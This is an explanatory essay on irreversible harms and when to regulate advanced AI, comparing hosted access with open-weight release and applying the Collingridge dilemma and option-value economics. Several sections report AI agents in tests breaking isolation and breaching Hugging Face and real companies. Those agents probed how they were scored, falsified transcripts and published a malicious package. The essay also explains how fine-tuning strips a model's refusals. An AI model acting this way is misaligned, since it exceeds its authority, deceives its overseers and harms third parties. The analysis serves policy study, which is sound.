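# Irreversible Harms and the Timing of Governance for Advanced AI

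## What makes a harm irreversible, and why timing is disputed

Governments that want to regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) must decide when to act as well as what to require. Much depends on whether anyone can correct a mistake afterwards, which varies a great deal with how an AI system is supplied, even for the same chatbot. If a company runs the chatbot on its own computers and people use it over the internet, the company can switch it off for everyone the same afternoon it starts giving dangerous advice. If the company has instead put the underlying model online as a file and thousands of people have downloaded it, the company can take down its own copy but cannot recall the ones already downloaded.

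The file contains the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open AI models, describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Under *hosted access*, the developer keeps the weights, and users only send requests and receive answers. In an *open-weight release*, the developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. A usable release includes slightly more than the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if the developer also supplies the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units the model reads), an account of the architecture, and code that runs the model.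 Developers usually keep the training data private, which is why "open-weight" means less than "open source".

A developer can start with hosted access and publish the weights later, but nobody can recall the weights once they are public. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of the risk. Some of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models, so the point does not come only from people with a commercial interest in closed models.

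### What counts as irreversible

An *irreversible harm* is a harm after which the people responsible could not restore the earlier state within the time that matters, even using every resource available to them. People also use the term more loosely, so it helps to distinguish it from related concepts.

Irreversibility is different from severity. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth, which is irreversible but needs no special policy to prevent it. Conversely, a fault that stops a country's card payments for a day is severe, but engineers can restore the system. Sunstein draws a comparison with American courts, where a plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction (an order that freezes matters before trial) has to show a likely harm that is both irreparable and serious. International texts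 are less precise. The Rio Declaration of 1992 calls for precaution against "serious or irreversible damage", which, read literally, includes irreversible damage that is trivial.

Cost is harder to separate, because Sunstein doubts that there is a clean line between reversible and irreversible harms. Developed land and some forests can return to something like their old state, at costs that range from moderate to prohibitive. Under the definition above, a harm on this continuum becomes irreversible when the responsible party lacks the means to reverse it. If a company leaks a million passwords, users can choose new ones, though the fix is tedious and expensive. No amount of money would reverse a leak of a million people's genetic records, because nobody can issue new genomes.

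A harm can also be irreversible because money cannot make up for it. Someone whose refrigerator is destroyed in a fire can buy another with the insurance money and be where she was before, but damages paid to a family do not bring back a person who has died. Sunstein argues that such losses differ in kind from money, so even a generous payment does not restore what was lost. His later article *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2017) extends the idea to losses for which the available remedy is not enough, or for which outsiders can never know whether it is. This matters for law because damages are one of its standard responses to harm.

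One objection threatens the whole concept of irreversibility. Because time runs one way, every loss is irreversible under a narrow enough description. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon, for example, will never get the afternoon back for work. Sunstein concedes this and replies that environmentalists mean large, lasting changes for the worse. In the definition, the phrase "the earlier state" has to exclude trivial losses in the same way, so somebody has to specify that state (as "a working refrigerator in the kitchen" rather than "this refrigerator"). Parties with something at stake will pick the description that suits them. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, the philosopher Neil Manson (2007) separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word and examines whether each is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. The sense that matters for AI policy is partly evaluative,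 since "the time that matters" depends on what people care about.

### Irreversible acts

An *irreversible act* is a decision that nobody can withdraw, such as publishing a file, whether or not it causes harm. Irreversible acts and irreversible harms can each occur without the other, as these invented cases show.

| | The harm is reversible | The harm is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone can withdraw the act** | A shop's hosted chatbot quotes the wrong prices. The shop switches it off and refunds its customers. | A hosted chatbot recommends a fatal dose of a drug. The operator switches it off within the hour, after a patient has died. |
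| **Nobody can withdraw the act** | A developer publishes the weights of a bookkeeping model that gets totals wrong. Copies remain in circulation, but users correct their books and change software. | A developer publishes the weights of a model that can help design a pathogen. Someone removes its safeguards and starts an outbreak that kills people. |

In the fatal dose case, the off-switch can't help the patient who died, but it protects the next one. After the outbreak there is no such switch, and a second group can use the same file. That group may not even have to repeat the technical work, because, as Tse and colleagues point out, once one person has stripped a model's safeguards, others can pass the altered copy around. But the release of the bookkeeping model was just as final as that of the pathogen model, so finality alone can't be a reason to forbid a release.

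Acts and harms can be more or less reversible, depending on who has to undo them, how fast, and with what resources. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), a paper on AI agents (programs that take actions on a computer for a user), sorts their actions into five classes of reversibility, R0 to R4. By default, its software requests approval for classes R2 to R4. In the paper's examples, an agent can delete a public message, but people who read it may remember it. An agent can also restore a file from a saved copy, but this can erase changes a colleague made in the meantime. The paper keeps severity separate from reversibility because even an action that someone can make good later may do serious harm first.

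The same questions apply to published weights. A developer can in practice reverse a mistaken upload by removing the file before anyone downloads it, but a day later it is too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that once weights are available for public download, nobody can roll back all the copies. Taking the file off a popular site may deter casual users, but motivated people can find copies stored or rehosted elsewhere. The host of a closed model can also give every user a fix, whereas the publisher of an open one has to hope that users install it. The largest models need a lot of computing power and skill to run and modify, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open models, those near the highest capability reached so far, to come mainly from well-resourced actors. This limits the danger by reducing the number of likely misusers, but it doesn't make the release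 any easier to reverse.

A harm that spreads quickly can become irreversible even when the tools to undo it exist. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a vulnerability in a widely used automated stock-trading tool. Regulators could halt the tool, but if losses cascade from firm to firm, they may have to step in before the harm has fully appeared.

### Rules before harm and rules after it

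An *ex ante* rule is a legal duty that applies before any harm has occurred, such as a test that a developer must run before release. An *ex post* rule is a legal consequence that follows harm, such as damages or a new law that a legislature passes in response. Ex post rules can also prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to be careful. Another advantage is that lawmakers who wait for harm can see what they are dealing with instead of having to guess.

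David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at the University of Aston in Britain, turned that last observation into a general problem, known as the *Collingridge dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society could still control it, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

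The dilemma is worse because people learn a technology's effects and lose control over it for the same reason. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that a technology's effects become evident only when people deploy it at scale and adjust their behaviour around it. Those same adjustments make the technology hard to change.

Collingridge calls this hardening *entrenchment*. Users contribute to it. As *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) summarises the idea, people grow accustomed to a technology and build social practices around it, so changing it costs money and loses goodwill. A school that has rewritten its exams around a chatbot would be a small example.

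Investment also entrenches a technology. Genus and Stirling list the features that Collingridge found in inflexible technologies, including long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in electricity supply. Planners forecast high demand as a precaution and build power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and demand rises until the forecast comes true, so expansion looks like the cautious choice at each step.

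People who profit from a technology also lobby against controls on it. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), describe how the European Commission had announced plans to revise the EU's AI Act even before the Act was fully in force. Commentators saw the influence of the Trump Administration, which had apparently pressed for looser rules on large American AI companies. Pressure also comes from supporters of regulation, such as the civil society groups that originally lobbied hard for the Act.

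An entrenched technology can still be reversed. Countries have closed working nuclear power stations, and Collingridge described control at that stage as "costly and slow", not impossible. His timetable fits a hosted model, where control erodes gradually as users and investors gather. It does not fit open-weight release, because the developer loses the ability to recall the model almost at once, possibly before it has any regular users. The early period in which change is easy may end on the day of release, and it will not return for that model.

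### Collingridge's remedy, and the dispute over timing

Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes others' proposals to make regulation agile enough to follow the technology, or to try to predict the technology's effects much earlier. Collingridge instead advised choosing technologies that remain correctable. According to Genus and Stirling, he assumed that people will make mistakes and asked how much it would cost to recover. He favoured decisions with a low "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves wrong, and low fixed costs when nobody could know the control cost in advance. He wanted society to keep several technical options open, preferred many small units to a few giant ones, and advised against decisions that could not be taken in small steps.

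Applied to AI, this advice seems to support both hosted access and open weights. A developer can tighten, pause or later open up hosted access, while publishing weights is a single large step. But Collingridge also distrusted dependence on a few large suppliers and on experts whom nobody outside can check. Tse and colleagues credit open weights with letting outside researchers examine a model and with spreading AI capability beyond a handful of firms. Genus and Stirling admit that the qualities Collingridge valued, including diversity and reversibility, sometimes compete, and the choice between hosted access and open weights is a clear example. His remedy does not settle that choice, but it does show what a developer gives up with each option.

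The dilemma arises less often than its starkest version implies, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*. Industrial countries have controlled many pollutants well, because even a new machine tends to emit substances whose effects scientists already understand. The article also credits civil aviation and nuclear power with good safety records, which it attributes to layers of precaution in equipment, training and procedure. Control has been less successful where the mechanism of harm was new, the risk depended on how people responded to the technology, or the technology itself was hard to define. The article puts AI in the last of these groups.

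According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, regulation usually lags and then catches up. That is a success only if nothing collapses or becomes irreversible in the meantime. The article cites an estimated 23,600 deaths a year from respiratory illness linked to American coal power in 2004, and 13,200 in 2010, after tighter controls. The rules had at least partly caught up, but they could not reverse the earlier deaths.

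The dispute over timing is therefore partly about whether AI will allow that sort of catching up. Some people, especially Silicon Valley libertarians, would wait until the problems are clearer. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser answer that waiting is also a decision, and compare it to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up. They are almost as wary of early rules. In the first days of steam trains, they write, authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at speeds above 20 miles an hour and neglected the exploding boilers. They propose passing rules and continually revising them, although they concede that institutions tend to prefer stability to revision.

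Revising later is a sensible approach to rules. A legislature can amend a statute that addressed the wrong danger, even if companies never recover what they spent on complying with it. But amending a statute cannot undo the release of an AI system. Revision works when the harm can still be prevented or repaired by the time the rules change, and someone has to judge in advance whether a particular harm meets that condition.

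That judgement leaves three questions. Does irreversibility justify rules before anyone has seen the harm, or can it also be a reason to wait? What can courts and legislatures still do once harm has happened? What would agreement between states require, given that people everywhere can download a model that a company in one country publishes?

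## AI releases and security failures that cannot be undone

Knowing which repairs have worked so far helps predict whether people will be able to repair a harm. A developer can sometimes *recall* an AI system by withdrawing it from all users, or *patch* it so that people can keep using it but it no longer does the dangerous thing. If harm has already happened, the victim may be able to restore what was there before, for instance from a backup. Failing that, somebody may be able to pay compensation. In the summer of 2026, companies had to try several of these remedies after a dispute over one release and a series of break-ins by AI agents, and the remedies repaired only some of the damage.

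### Switching off a hosted model

On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong protections against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer of these protections and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later the US government made Anthropic restrict both. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), the order came from the Department of Commerce, which cited national security concerns about possible *jailbreaks*, or prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

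The order was an export control that barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

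According to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*, Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow flaw. But once the company complied with a single order, the model became unavailable everywhere. A car maker recalling a faulty brake, by contrast, has to persuade each owner to visit a garage.

Anthropic was also able to patch the problem. The government had acted on a report from Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that monitors a conversation and blocks harmful requests. The company says the new classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one did. Everyone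 who came back on 1 July got the new classifier automatically.

Neither remedy could retract the answers that Fable 5 had already given. Anyone who had extracted attack code between 9 and 12 June still had it. The harm was probably small in this case, because Anthropic found that every model it tried, including some much less capable ones, could produce the same demonstration. Readers might discount that finding because the company was testing its own product during a dispute with its regulator. Anthropic also says that government researchers examined the old and new safeguards and judged both very strong, but that judgment doesn't show whether other models could produce the demonstration.

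If the finding is right, it also means that suspending Fable 5 did not make the capability unavailable. One of the models that matched Fable 5 was Kimi K2.7, which belongs to a Chinese family of open-weight models. During the suspension, anyone who wanted the same demonstration could have got it from another company's service or from a model on their own computer.

### Staged access

Developers can also use *staged access*, in which they first give a model to a small group they have vetted, then widen the group if nothing goes wrong. For example, the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June, four days before lifting the controls altogether, and Anthropic continued to discuss access for its other partners. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI complied with a similar government request when it launched GPT-5.6 at about the same time, starting with "a small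 group of trusted partners". OpenAI added that this kind of oversight should not become the long-term default.

A developer can reverse each step as long as it keeps the weights, and reversing is easier while the group is small because fewer people lose a service they depend on and the developer knows who they are. That knowledge would have spared Anthropic its problem with nationality. A smaller group also limits how much harmful output can accumulate before somebody notices a fault.

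Releasing a model to a small group first mostly reduces the number of chances for something to go wrong, but it does not limit how much damage any one member can do. If an attacker takes over a partner's account, one afternoon of access to a model like Mythos 5 may be enough to cause irreversible harm.

### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer recall or patch the copies people download. It also loses most of its safeguards. According to its description of Fable 5, Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests, uses classifiers to block such requests during the conversation, and later analyses how people have been using the model. Only the trained refusals are in the weights. The host runs the classifiers as separate systems and must see the traffic to do the later analysis, so somebody who downloads the weights can run the model without either.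 A developer could publish a classifier with the model, but the person who downloads them would decide whether to switch it on.

A model's trained refusals are included when its weights are released, but a determined user can remove them. Refusals are stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities, so anyone with the weights can continue the training, using examples in which the model complies, until it no longer refuses. This takes far less computing power than building the model did, because the knowledge is already in the weights and only the refusals have to change. If Anthropic published the weights of Fable 5, for example, someone could retrain them to produce something close to Mythos 5, which the company gives only to partners it trusts.

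Demand for models with their refusals removed is large, if the available figure is right. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* cites a claim by ThreatDown, a security vendor, that it found more than 6,000 models described by their publishers as "guardrail-free" on Hugging Face, the main website where developers share AI models. ThreatDown says these models were downloaded a total of 22 million times in 30 days. The company sells protection against this kind of threat, and the number of users may be much lower because automated systems can download the same file many times. The "guardrail-free" label also doesn't indicate how capable a model is. Still, even if there were only 220,000 users, a hundredth of the download count, no developer could track them all down.

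After an open release, the remaining option is to protect the things that someone might attack. When a software company fixes a vulnerability, the fix works against every model and every human attacker, so the permanence of an open release matters less where defenders can quickly change the target. It matters more for targets that are slow to change, such as old hospital equipment that people are afraid to update, and most of all for human bodies. Nobody can recall a model that is good at finding bugs in web browsers or one that is good at designing pathogens, but defenders can do much more to protect browsers than to protect people from pathogens.

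### Withholding a capability

A closed developer that finds a dangerous capability in its model can decline to offer it, but this keeps the capability from everyone else only until other developers catch up. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. With that lag, a capability that first appears in a closed model in January would be available for anyone to download around May.

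If dangerous abilities come along with general ability, then a developer that withholds a model only delays the spread of those abilities. Other developers will reach the same level, and one of them may publish its model's weights. Switching off the first developer's model would then be much less effective, because users who lose access could turn to the published weights. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI predicts that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon match the hacking ability of the models it was testing that summer.

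The four-month lag between closed and open models is an estimate for models in general, and it may be wrong for a particular skill. An open model could match a closed one on standard tests and still be much worse at planning a long attack, for example. If the lag is measured from the closed model's public release, it also leaves out any time the developer had the model in private. The lag is this short because some developers choose to release open models close to the frontier, and it would lengthen if they stopped.

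Four months can also make a large difference if defenders use them. The reason for giving Mythos 5 to security teams first is that they can find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers have a comparable tool, and each fix lasts after the head start ends. Four months seem much less useful against an unknown pathogen, because developing, testing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer, and nobody would know which vaccine to make.

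NDTV Profit mentions critics who argued that the Fable 5 suspension gave Chinese open-source developers valuable time. The suspension lasted 18 days, about a seventh of the lead on Epoch's estimate. It probably shortened the lead by less than that, because the order stopped Anthropic from serving its models but not from developing the next ones.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model, retrain it and pass it on, just like someone who downloads an open release. Most of the differences between the two make theft worse. Outside researchers can't study the stolen model or build anything useful with it, as they can with an open release. The thief will often keep the copy secret, so the developer may not learn that it exists. Fewer people have a stolen model, at least at first, but they are likely to have the money and computing power to use it well.

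*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, sorts possible thieves into five groups, from least to most capable: amateurs; professionals looking for easy opportunities; crime syndicates and insiders; the routine operations of the most capable state agencies; and those agencies' top-priority operations. It defines five corresponding security levels. A company at level three could probably stop crime syndicates and anyone weaker, but not a state. The report lists 38 distinct ways to steal weights and concludes that protecting them from the most capable attackers would take much more investment over several years.

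RAND's scale ranks human attackers. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models, which the company was testing as agents, broke into one of its research clusters, a group of linked computers. They gained administrator access and reached the secret keys to OpenAI's cloud services. OpenAI's response included tightening access to its model weights. A lab that has reached one of RAND's higher levels against outsiders may therefore still have to protect its weights from the software it runs internally.

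The clean-up also showed how hard it is for a developer to keep track of its own copies of weights, even when it has every reason to hurry. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, staff had reported by 23 July that the whole family of models involved was shut down and its weights were locked. Six days later, on 29 July, they found one more *checkpoint*, a saved version of a model, and shut that down too. The company moved the checkpoints into restricted storage, deleted the copies from their original locations and began *rekeying* them, which means replacing the encryption keys that protect them.

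Rekeying protects the copies that OpenAI still holds, but would not affect a readable copy that had already been stolen. Weights differ from other things hackers steal, such as passwords, mainly because the company cannot cancel them, so a stolen model keeps working. Training a better model would not disable the stolen copy, and compensation is unlikely if the thief works for a foreign government.

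Open models eventually catch up, so a stolen model gives the thief only a temporary advantage. If equally capable models are free to download four months after its release, the advantage lasts about four months, or somewhat longer if the thief takes the model before release. But the thief may need only a few weeks to do something irreversible.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had turned off its usual safeguards to see their full ability. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents still exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about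 700 joined the attack. The three investigated for METR, which evaluates AI models, and spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Most of them already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed it would not be enough. As a result, OpenAI writes, their actions did not improve their scores.

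The dates below are from OpenAI's technical report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in OpenAI's training runs reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team notices. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff on call advise that there is no need to stop the run. |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline, adds restrictions and resumes its tests. |
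| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has detected the intrusion, announces it without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate. It finds the connection and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model that was mainly responsible. |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in within days, but OpenAI took nine days from its start to work out that its own agents were behind it. By then, 55 days had passed since agents first reached the internet. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that the company admitted earlier signals could have led to an earlier response. The agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to administrative control across several clusters in under 13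 hours. Even a victim that detected the attack in two days, which is fast by ordinary standards, would have been too late to prevent most of the damage.

Much of that damage was repairable. Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials they had taken. It checked its published software and found it clean, and saw no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets. OpenAI rebuilt the research cluster that its agents had taken over.

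Nobody can undo the copying. The agents downloaded four private repositories of Hugging Face's code and some private data, part of which they placed in public datasets. The companies can delete those copies, but that doesn't rule out that someone else found them first. Hugging Face can no longer rely on its code being secret, but it can look for weaknesses in the code and fix them before an attacker finds them. The data included material from a private *benchmark*, a set of test problems for AI models that is only useful while models have not seen the answers. Its owners can replace the problems by spending labour and money on new ones. Personal data could not be replaced this way, and when Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it was still working out whether the attack had affected any customers.

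The agents also altered one private code repository and proposed a change to Hugging Face's software, but the change never reached a release. Thousands of other organisations download files that Hugging Face hosts. If the agents had planted something harmful in those files, the repair would have required fixing machines that Hugging Face does not control.

### Anthropic's three breaches

A smaller version of that did happen during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, which OpenAI's disclosure prompted the company to review. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error at Irregular, the outside firm that ran the tests, had left the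 machines connected.

In the incident Anthropic considers the most serious, the model Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share a name with the test's fictional target. It took login credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that the model eventually identified the system as probably real but continued, in some runs because it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. In another incident, an unreleased research model broke into an internet application, concluded that it was real and unconnected with the test, and stopped.

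The remaining incident is the most instructive about reversibility. Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and published it on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers download Python components. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware, and the model used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's systems.

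Removing the package kept it from reaching more machines, but each of the 15 already affected still needs its owner to find out what happened and clean it up. Taking down model weights uploaded by mistake would similarly leave any downloaded copies in place. One difference is that the package did harm as soon as a machine ran it, whereas a weights file does nothing until somebody decides to use it.

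Discovery took much longer than it had at Hugging Face. The earliest incident dates from April. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July after seeing suspicious records and identified all three incidents the next day. It began notifying the victims on 27 July, at least twelve weeks after the first incident. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything, and at the end of July the company was still trying to contact the third.

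For those twelve weeks, an easy repair did not happen. Changing a stolen password takes minutes, but the victim has to know it was stolen. Whether a harm is reversible "in the time that matters" can therefore depend as much on the victim's monitoring as on the kind of damage. It depends little on the cause. Anthropic describes the breaches as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That distinction is important for preventing future breaches, but it doesn't change the fact that the database rows have been exposed.

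### The case that these worries are overstated

The same events could also seem reassuring. According to available accounts, the break-ins killed nobody and destroyed nothing of great value. The companies involved fixed the flaws, changed the credentials and published what had happened. Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents* cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. It also reports Anthropic's claim that the tests ran without the safeguards on its public models, and that those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour.

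This is a fair description of the known incidents. But Anthropic found its three only because a competitor's announcement prompted it to search, and the victims it reached had noticed nothing. Undiscovered incidents are missing from the sample, and nobody has contained them. The records may also become less reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined, although only on a small scale. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. That is one person's judgement, and the incident can't confirm it, because it shows that people contained these particular agents but provides very little evidence about more capable ones.

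Containment also depended on who held the weights. OpenAI could stop its model on 25 July because every copy it knew of was on its own computers. If the weights had been public or stolen, other people could have kept running the model even after OpenAI repaired its servers.

Supporters of open models can answer that no published model was involved in any of these break-ins. The models that carried them out belonged to two closed developers, which were running them privately with the safeguards off. An open-weight model also helped with the defence, when Hugging Face needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the agents had done. Hugging Face first tried leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands and the providers' systems could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2,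 an open-weight model, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and Hugging Face did not have to send any stolen credentials outside the company.

This is good evidence that open weights meet a defensive need that hosted models were not meeting. Staged access could meet part of it by giving security teams a hosted model with fewer restrictions. But the teams would have to pass vetting before they were attacked, and they would still have to send sensitive data to another company and depend on the service staying up. A team that relied on Mythos 5 would have lost access overnight on 12 June through no fault of its own. Nobody could have taken GLM-5.2 away, and for defenders this is part of the value of an open model.

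Hugging Face says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The experience also doesn't show that developers should publish their most capable models. Hugging Face tried frontier models first, then switched to GLM-5.2, which was good enough. If defenders can do most of their work with open models that are some months behind, holding back the newest weights hinders them less than the example first suggests. How much less will vary with the task, and one log analysis is limited evidence.

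The publication of GLM-5.2 is also a real case of an irreversible act that did some good. Whether a release does more good than harm depends on what people can do with the model. Developers have to estimate that before publishing, and the Hugging Face attack suggests that their usual method, testing one agent at a time, can underestimate it. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Anyone with enough computers can run hundreds of copies of a published model together, so a model that looks harmless when one copy is tested may still do harm in use.

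## When irreversibility is a reason to wait

A developer that does not know whether its model is dangerous can publish the weights, shelve them for good, or hold them back for a while and try to find out. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis usually compares only publishing and shelving. It multiplies each gain and loss by its probability, adds the results, and supports publishing if the total is above zero. Economists showed in 1974 that this method is biased towards the irreversible choice whenever the people deciding will know more later.

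### The value of keeping a choice open

A government that leaves a valley wild this year can still build on it next year, when it may know more about what the valley is worth. If it builds this year, it loses that choice. Economists studying such decisions about wild land, Arrow and Fisher (1974) in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry (1974) in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, assigned a separate value to keeping a choice open until the decision-maker knows more. This is called *option value*.

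Analysts had been leaving out option value by replacing uncertain future benefits with their average, as if no new information would ever arrive. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that he had done this too. He adds that option value does not depend on disliking risk, so even a decision-maker who cares only about the average result should count it.

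In an invented example, a developer can publish a model's weights now or one period later. If the model is safe, it earns 10 in each period after release. With probability 0.2 it is harmful, in which case it earns 10 in the first period but loses 60 in the second. Publishing now therefore earns 10 in the first period and has an expected value of −4 in the second (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60). The total is 6, so publishing now is worthwhile under ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

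Suppose that tests will reveal the truth by the start of the second period. A developer that waits gives up the first 10 and then publishes only if the model is safe, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Waiting is better, even though publishing immediately has a positive value.

| Situation | Release now | Hold back for one period | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can withdraw the release, and waiting reveals the truth | 10 + 8 − 12 = 6 | 8 | Hold back |
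| The developer can withdraw the release before it does harm, and learns the truth in time | 10 + 8 = 18 | 8 | Release now |
| Nobody can withdraw the release, and waiting reveals nothing | 10 + 8 − 12 = 6 | 0 | Release now |

The last row has a zero because a developer that waits and learns nothing has the same odds in the second period as before. Publishing then would be worth 8 − 12 = −4, so it never publishes. Publishing at the start is worthwhile only because the first period brings profit without any loss.

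If waiting reveals whether a release would cause harm, the developer loses a certain 10 by waiting and avoids an expected loss of 12. If the probability of harm is *p*, waiting is better when 60*p* > 10, so when *p* is above about 17%. But publishing has a positive expected value until *p* reaches about 29%. Between those two figures, a developer using ordinary cost-benefit analysis would approve releases that it ought to postpone.

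In Fisher's model, the option value in this example is E[max(*B*, 0)] − max(E[*B*], 0), where *B* is the second-period result of publishing, 0 is the result of not publishing, and E is the probability-weighted average over the possible cases. Someone who learns which case is true before choosing gets 10 in the safe case and 0 in the harmful one, an average of 8. Someone who has to choose before learning expects −4 from publishing, so they don't publish and get 0. The option value is therefore 8. It can never be negative, because a person who receives information can always ignore it.

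Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar idea for companies in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that could build a factory now or later holds something like a financial option to buy a share at a fixed price, and building uses up the option. Fisher argues that their measure and his are equivalent, but they differ in this example. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is 2, because the right to postpone raises the developer's best available result from 6 to 8. Fisher's measure is 8, the value of the information to a developer that has already decided to hold back. Fisher's proof cancels terms that are equal only if holding back would be best even without learning, which is not the case here.

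In *Metis AI*, Li (2026) applies the theory to AI systems that take actions, and argues that systems built to maximise expected value will commit to irreversible actions too early. This is true of a system that treats each decision as a one-off. But option value is the expected gain from being able to choose later, so a system that planned ahead properly would include it when calculating expected value.

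### What waiting needs in order to pay

According to the OECD, option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn more. The table shows that removing either irreversibility or learning makes immediate release the better choice. Someone must also be able to act on what they learn.

In this example, waiting is better only if release is completely or almost irreversible. If the developer has a probability *w* of withdrawing the model before it does harm, releasing now is worth 6 + 12*w*, which beats waiting once *w* exceeds one in six. A developer that publishes the weights has almost no chance of withdrawing the model in time. One that hosts its model will often have a better chance than one in six, though the attack on Hugging Face shows that even a host can be too slow.

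What we learn by waiting has to be reliable as well as timely. Suppose that tests catch only some harmful models and never flag a safe one. If they catch half of the harmful models, waiting is worth 8 − 6 = 2, much less than releasing at once. Waiting is better than releasing at once only if the tests catch more than five in six. This is a demanding standard for tests that examine one agent at a time. On these numbers, a pause in which nobody improves the tests would achieve little.

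Arrow and Fisher also assumed that the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". If people can discover a model's dangers only by using it, they learn nothing by holding it back, and the last row of the table applies.

Finally, waiting helps only if whoever learns that a model is dangerous can keep it from being published. A developer might wait, get a bad test result and publish anyway because its investors are impatient, losing the first period's earnings without avoiding the harm. The same happens if a rival publishes an equally dangerous model in the meantime. *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* explains why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy. That is a reason for governments to be involved, since a rule that binds every developer stops rivals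 from publishing a dangerous model while others wait, though only within the government's jurisdiction.

### When better knowledge ahead favours less caution

In the example, better tests always strengthen the case for waiting, because they raise the value of holding back and leave the value of an irrevocable release unchanged. But when the choice is a matter of degree, such as how much to emit or how much to save, expecting to learn more is not always a reason to be more cautious now, as Larry Epstein showed in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980).

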